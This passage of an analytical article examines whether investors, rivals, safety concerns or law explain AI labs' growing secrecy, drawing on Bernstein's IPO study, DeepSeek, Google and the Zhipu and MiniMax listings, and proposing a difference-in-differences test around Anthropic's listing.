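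Selection by companies can't explain most of the general rise in code sharing, because universities write most of the papers and the rise began before companies' share peaked. Coakley and colleagues also tested whether conferences had caused the rise by giving authors checklists of what to disclose. Sharing was already increasing before the checklists arrived, and they found no evidence that sharing sped up afterwards. They think researchers had come to value openness more.

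Citations are a rough measure of how useful other researchers find a paper. Gnewuch and Ruas found that the median industry-funded paper from 2018 to 2022 had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with only public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no declared funding. This makes it unlikely that companies were publishing only what they no longer needed before ChatGPT, since such papers should have been less useful to other researchers. High citation counts don't prove that companies gave away anything they would have preferred to keep, because some of the most cited company papers describe free tools such as PyTorch, Meta's software for building AI models, which Meta wants as many people as possible to use. Most of the known restrictions came after ChatGPT, so the same comparison for papers from 2024 and 2025 would be a better test.

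## How to test whether investors cause the withholding

Suppose a lab disclosed 60 of 100 details about its best model in 2022 and 35 of 100 in 2025. In those three years it gained a profitable product, a close rival, several copyright lawsuits, a model that can help people break into computers, and many new shareholders. Any of these, alone or together, could explain why it now discloses less.

Researchers can look for cases where the explanations predict different things, or for a company where one possible cause changed while the others stayed roughly the same.

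### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What the company withholds | When | Which companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Methods that support its valuation, and results that make it look weak even if no rival could use them | Before a funding round or listing, or after a fall in the share price | Companies that need new money, or whose shareholders can remove the managers |
| Rivals | Methods that others could copy and don't yet have | After a rival catches up, and only until rivals find the method themselves | Any lab with close competitors, including self-funded ones |
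| Safety and security | Whatever would help an attacker, even if it has no commercial value | Once models become dangerous enough, and until defences are ready | Any lab that can produce such work, including universities |
| Law | Sources of training data, and findings that someone could use in court | After a lawsuit, ruling or new law, and around a share offering | Any organization that a court or regulator can reach, especially a rich one |

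Investor pressure and fear of rivals could both lead a company to hide a training method, so finding one hidden does little to show which is the cause. A hidden test result that rivals could not use is more informative, as is a method that a company still hides a year after a competitor published it, because fear of copying cannot explain either.

### Google DeepMind and DeepSeek

Google has had public shareholders since 2004, including when it published the transformer in 2017 and when it tightened its publication rules after ChatGPT came out. Having public shareholders therefore can't explain the change by itself. Google's competition changed greatly when ChatGPT came out, which points to rivalry as the cause.

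Shareholders can become more demanding without any change in who owns the company. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after an advertisement showed its new chatbot, Bard, making a factual mistake. Investors cared about the mistake largely because OpenAI was already ahead, so competition and shareholder pressure may both have led Google to withhold research. To separate the two, it helps to ask whether Google would have tightened its publication rules even if its shareholders had stayed calm.

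A researcher could look for times when pressure from investors rose and pressure from competitors did not, or the reverse. For example, Alphabet's shares might fall because of an antitrust ruling, or rise while a competitor was pulling ahead. If reviewers became stricter after the ruling, investors would be the better explanation. Google's known rule changes are too few for this test, but its decisions on individual papers might be enough. There should be many of these decisions, because researchers often had to persuade several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing, according to the Financial Times text that Slashdot quoted.

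DeepSeek had no outside investors until June 2026, and it published R1 before then despite having strong rivals. Rivalry alone therefore doesn't always make a company secretive, although DeepSeek was behind and had less to lose by publishing than Google did.

DeepSeek has kept publishing since the investors arrived. In September it released V4.1-Flash and disclosed that the model has 552 billion parameters and uses 8 billion of them at a time to read text and 16 billion to write it (Song [宋], 2026, *DeepSeek 完成史上最大规模融资*). In October it released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models for customers (Kong [孔], 2026, *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑*). DeepInfer could help competitors cut their costs, but it doesn't show them how to train a better model.

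Kong reported that Liang, DeepSeek's founder, also defended openness at a closed meeting with the investors this year, telling them that releasing models was good for business. Liang said AI might come to make up a tenth of the world economy, which was too much for one company to keep to itself, and that the more a company thought about its own share, the less likely it was to succeed.

This counts against the idea that outside money quickly makes a lab secretive. It is weaker evidence about investors with real power, because Liang still controls the company. Many of the new backers are industrial companies in fields such as chips and electricity, which may profit when more people use AI. The money also came only a few months ago, so DeepSeek may have planned these releases before then.

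A stock market listing may soon provide a harder test. Gonzalez (2026), in *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*, reported that DeepSeek twice raised its target for the second funding round and that analysts thought the round prepared the way for a listing. Kong cited media reports that DeepSeek planned to file its prospectus by the end of 2026 and list in Shanghai in 2027.

### Bernstein's study of companies that went public

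Economists studying how going public affects a company's inventions have faced a similar problem. Companies tend to go public just after a breakthrough, so their next inventions would probably look worse even if going public had no effect.

Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, avoided this problem by comparing American companies that went public with companies that applied to do so and then withdrew. Many withdrew because the stock market fell soon after they applied. A two-month fall in the NASDAQ index has little to do with how good one company's research will be over the next five years, so its effect on which companies list is roughly random.

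An earlier version of the study, Bernstein (2011), covered 1,488 companies that listed and 323 that withdrew their applications between 1985and 2003. In the two months after applying, the index rose by an average of 3% for companies that listed and fell by an average of 6% for those that withdrew. The paper explains the method with three imaginary kinds of company. The version below uses invented numbers. If they stayed private, strong companies would score 150 for patent quality, middling ones 120 and weak ones 90. Listing lowers any company's score by 40.

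| Company | If the market rises | If the market falls |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lists, scores 110 | Lists, scores 110 |
| Middling | Lists, scores 80 | Stays private, scores 120 |
| Weak | Stays private, scores 90 | Stays private, scores 90 |
| Average score | 93.3 | 106.7 |

If all six outcomes are equally common, companies that listed score 100 on average (110, 110 and 80), and so do companies that stayed private (120, 90 and 90). A simple comparison would therefore miss the damage completely. Bernstein's method compares the columns instead:

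Effect of listing = difference in average score / difference in share of companies that list

The average is 13.3 points lower when the market rises, and the share of companies that list is one-third higher. Dividing −13.3 by one-third gives −40, which is the right answer.

Bernstein found that going public reduced the quality of a company's patents by about 40%, measured by how often later patents cited them, but did not change the number of patents. According to Andrews (2013), a Stanford summary of the research, inventors were about 18% more likely to leave companies that listed, and the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48%. The companies made up for some of this by buying technology. Almost a third of their patents in the five years after listing came from businesses they had acquired.

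Bernstein also found that the index did not predict patent quality once firms had decided whether to list, which suggests that the market affected patents only by affecting who listed. Listing harmed patent quality less where the chief executive also chaired the board and so had more protection from shareholders. This supports the idea that managers choose safer projects when they worry about how investors will react.

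The study is the best evidence in this area that investors can change what researchers do, but it is weaker evidence about secrecy. Because patents are public, a company whose patents become less important may be having fewer good ideas, or it may be keeping its best ones as trade secrets. Bernstein favors the explanation that companies moved to more conventional projects, and the departure of inventors fits that. Research papers could follow a different pattern from patents, because a company can publish a training method that it could never patent, or patent a device without writing a paper about it.

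The study also doesn't compare companies that have investors with companies that don't. About half of those that withdrew had venture capital. The study's estimate applies only to the middling companies in the table, which would list in a good market and withdraw in a bad one. Anthropic may not be one of them, because it went ahead after some investors had lowered the valuation they were discussing from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion. Song cites a Reuters report for that change.

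Wies and Moorman (2015), in *Going Public*, reached the compatible conclusion that companies innovated more, and with more variety, after going public, but took fewer risks and produced fewer breakthroughs. Counting an AI lab's papers could miss a similar change.

### A test around Anthropic's listing

Anthropic came under pressure from public shareholders when it listed on 19 November 2026. Researchers could test whether that pressure led it to withhold more research by using difference-in-differences, the method used in the study of companies that lost analyst coverage.

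Researchers would first need a way to measure withholding. Counting Anthropic's papers on making models more capable would be useless, because the company's policy already holds most of them back and the count has little room to fall. Researchers would do better to write a list of 100 questions about each leading model, such as how much computing power the company used and how it rewarded correct reasoning, and to score only what the company has published. Where possible, the scorers should not know which company they are scoring. The list must also stay the same for the whole study, since Stanford's transparency scores became hard to compare across years when the questions changed.

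It would also help to track the number of safety papers, which Anthropic does publish and could cut, and the age of the newest Anthropic model that each paper examines. If papers from early 2026 studied models that were two months old and papers from 2028 study models that are nine months old, the company is probably waiting longer to publish.

Google and Meta are the most useful comparisons because they compete with Anthropic and have had public shareholders throughout. In March, Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) described DeepMind as the only major lab in the race not also pursuing a listing. Private labs would make a better contrast, but they are going public. OpenAI expects to list in the first half of 2027, and Moonshot reportedly plans to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter. xAI belongs to SpaceX, which went public in June, according to CBS News.

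The calculation is simple. Suppose that Anthropic answers 46 of the questions before the listing and 36 after it, while the comparison companies go from 36 to 31:

Effect = (36 − 46) − (31 − 36) = −5

The listing would then explain five points of Anthropic's ten-point fall, if Anthropic's score would otherwise have moved like the others. Researchers should check that the scores had moved together before the listing.

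The "before" period should end well ahead of the October prospectus, because managers knew a listing was coming and may have changed their behaviour early. April 2024 to March 2026 is a reasonable choice. The "after" period could run from January 2027 to the end of 2028, which allows time for several new models.

The months in between are unreliable partly because of the law. Bernstein (2011) explained that while an American filing is pending, a company can't give new information to selected investors or banks, and must update its public registration statement with anything new it discloses. Lawyers usually advise against publicity that might look like an attempt to sell shares, often until 25 days after trading begins, which for Anthropic would be mid-December. Ordinary business announcements can continue, but a cautious lawyer might delay a paper with a spectacular result. A legal delay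 should end soon after the listing, whereas the effect of shareholders should last.

Other events could also mislead a researcher. The cryptography announcement came 16 days after the listing, and a careless researcher would blame shareholders for the secrecy even though OpenAI, which has not listed, made the same decision. DeepMind has a new leader, who might change its rules and distort the comparison. If Anthropic publishes less, its competitors may respond by publishing less too. The gap between them would then stay small even though the listing had made the whole industry more secretive.

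The hardest problem is the small number of companies. If Anthropic were compared with four others, it would have a one in five chance of showing the largest fall by luck alone. Researchers commonly want that chance to be no more than one in 20, which would require 19 comparison companies, and there aren't that many frontier labs. They could instead combine several listings from different dates, including those planned for 2027.

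The test has no results yet. Papers that Anthropic has released since 19 November almost certainly describe work it finished earlier, and the company is still within the usual 25-day period. Even a clear result in 2028 could show only whether public shareholders add to the pressure, not how much the private investors Anthropic relied on before it listed had already created.

### What Zhipu and MiniMax have released since listing

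Two Chinese labs have been public for longer. Zhipu (Z.ai) listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 (Caixin Global, 2026), and MiniMax followed the next day. Both were losing money. MiniMax lost $512 million on revenue of $53.4 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to Caixin Global.

| Date in 2026 | Company and model | What it released |
|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax-M2.5 | Weights with few restrictions, but no training data |
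| March | MiniMax-M2.7 | Paid access only, with weights later for non-commercial use |
| June | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 | Announced as open source |
| August | Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash | Weights |
| October | MiniMax-M3.1 Flash | Open-source release |
| November | MiniMax's H3-Image | Open-source release |
| November | Zhipu's GLM-5.4 | Access for subscribers, with weights promised but no date |

In the spring, these companies seemed to support the argument that investors cause the withholding. MiniMax released M2.5 with open weights in February, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Minimax-M2.5*. A month later, it followed Zhipu's lead and kept a model's weights closed for the first time, according to ciw.news' *MiniMax closes its weights as China's open-source era fades* (2026). When MiniMax eventually released M2.7's weights, the licence (MiniMax, 2026) required written permission for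 any commercial use.

The rest of the year fits less well. In June, Zhipu said it would release GLM-5.2, its most powerful model at the time, as open source. Chang (2026) reports in *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* that the company's shares rose by as much as 48% the next trading day. By midday, the gain had fallen to about 28%. Shareholders evidently didn't think that giving away the weights would ruin the company. But they may have just liked the model, because Zhipu launched it the same weekend, along with a subscription that cost a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium plans.

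Zhipu released the weights of a smaller model in August, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). Kong lists M3.1 Flash among October's open-source releases, and a headline on 第一财经 (Yicai)'s *智谱MaaS平台开发者数量突破1000万 GLM开源模型Token调用占比超60%* (2026) records MiniMax's image model in November. Zhipu might want to stay open because, according to the same article, its GLM models accounted for over 60% of the text that customers of the software company Databricks processed with open-weight models.

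GLM-5.4 is harder to classify. Zhipu offered it to subscribers on 23 November, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). The company said it would open the model to other software developers after a safety assessment and planned to release the weights "responsibly", according to 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). A delay for safety reasons also gives Zhipu some weeks when only paying customers can use the model. If Zhipu releases the weights soon, the delay will look much like the one for Kimi K3.1 Pro at Moonshot, which is still a private company.

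Alibaba, which has been public for years, also kept Qwen 3.6-Plus closed, according to the developer site besthub.dev. If companies without new shareholders were also becoming more restrictive, the listings explain less of what MiniMax did in March. The timing is also unclear, because Zhipu began preparing for a listing in April 2025 and could have felt pressure from future shareholders long before January. Zhipu and MiniMax are now preparing second listings in mainland China, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026).

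All of this concerns the release of weights, which is easy to check. Nobody appears to have measured whether either company's technical reports became less detailed after January, though that matters more for testing whether investors make labs hide their methods.

### The missing data

To measure withholding properly, outsiders would need three kinds of internal record.

The most important evidence for this test is a list of findings that nobody submitted for publication. Two labs that each publish 60 papers differ greatly in openness if one finished 60 studies and the other finished 200. Researchers who expect their lab to refuse publication may never write the paper, so even a full list of the papers it blocked would miss many findings.

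A company's records of its pre-publication reviews could show what managers worried about. A useful record would include the date, the reviewer's reason, and whether the company allowed, changed or blocked the paper. A researcher could then check whether the company blocked more papers before funding rounds or after competitors' releases. But reviewers may not write down their real reasons if they expect outsiders to read the records.

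Measuring the delay requires the date the researchers finished the work and the date of publication. Without both, a reader can't distinguish a six-month embargo from six months of slow writing.

Companies are unlikely to publish these records, because doing so would reveal the findings they want to hide. But an outside auditor could read them in confidence and publish only totals. Anthropic had a similar arrangement with METR, so this is possible. Lawsuits might also make some records public, but only for companies that have been sued.

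### A checklist for claims about secrecy

These questions apply to most claims about secrecy at AI companies. The answers here are for the claim "AI labs stopped publishing because of investors."

1. **Which labs?** The sentence covers all of them, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have investors and still release a lot.
2. **What did they stop publishing?** Papers with company authors have become more numerous. Several American labs now give fewer details about their leading models.
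3. **Did the investors come first?** Google had public shareholders for 13 years before it published the transformer.
4. **What else changed at the same time?** ChatGPT created a large market, and lawsuits and more dangerous models followed within a few years.
5. **Would another explanation predict the same secrets?** Fear of rivals predicts most of the hidden methods. It doesn't predict hiding unflattering results.
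6. **What happened at a similar company without the investors?** DeepSeek was open before it took outside money and has stayed open so far, which gives the sentence no support.
7. **How does the speaker know?** A reviewer who saw papers blocked before a funding round would be a good witness. Someone who noticed only that a report was short would not know the reason.
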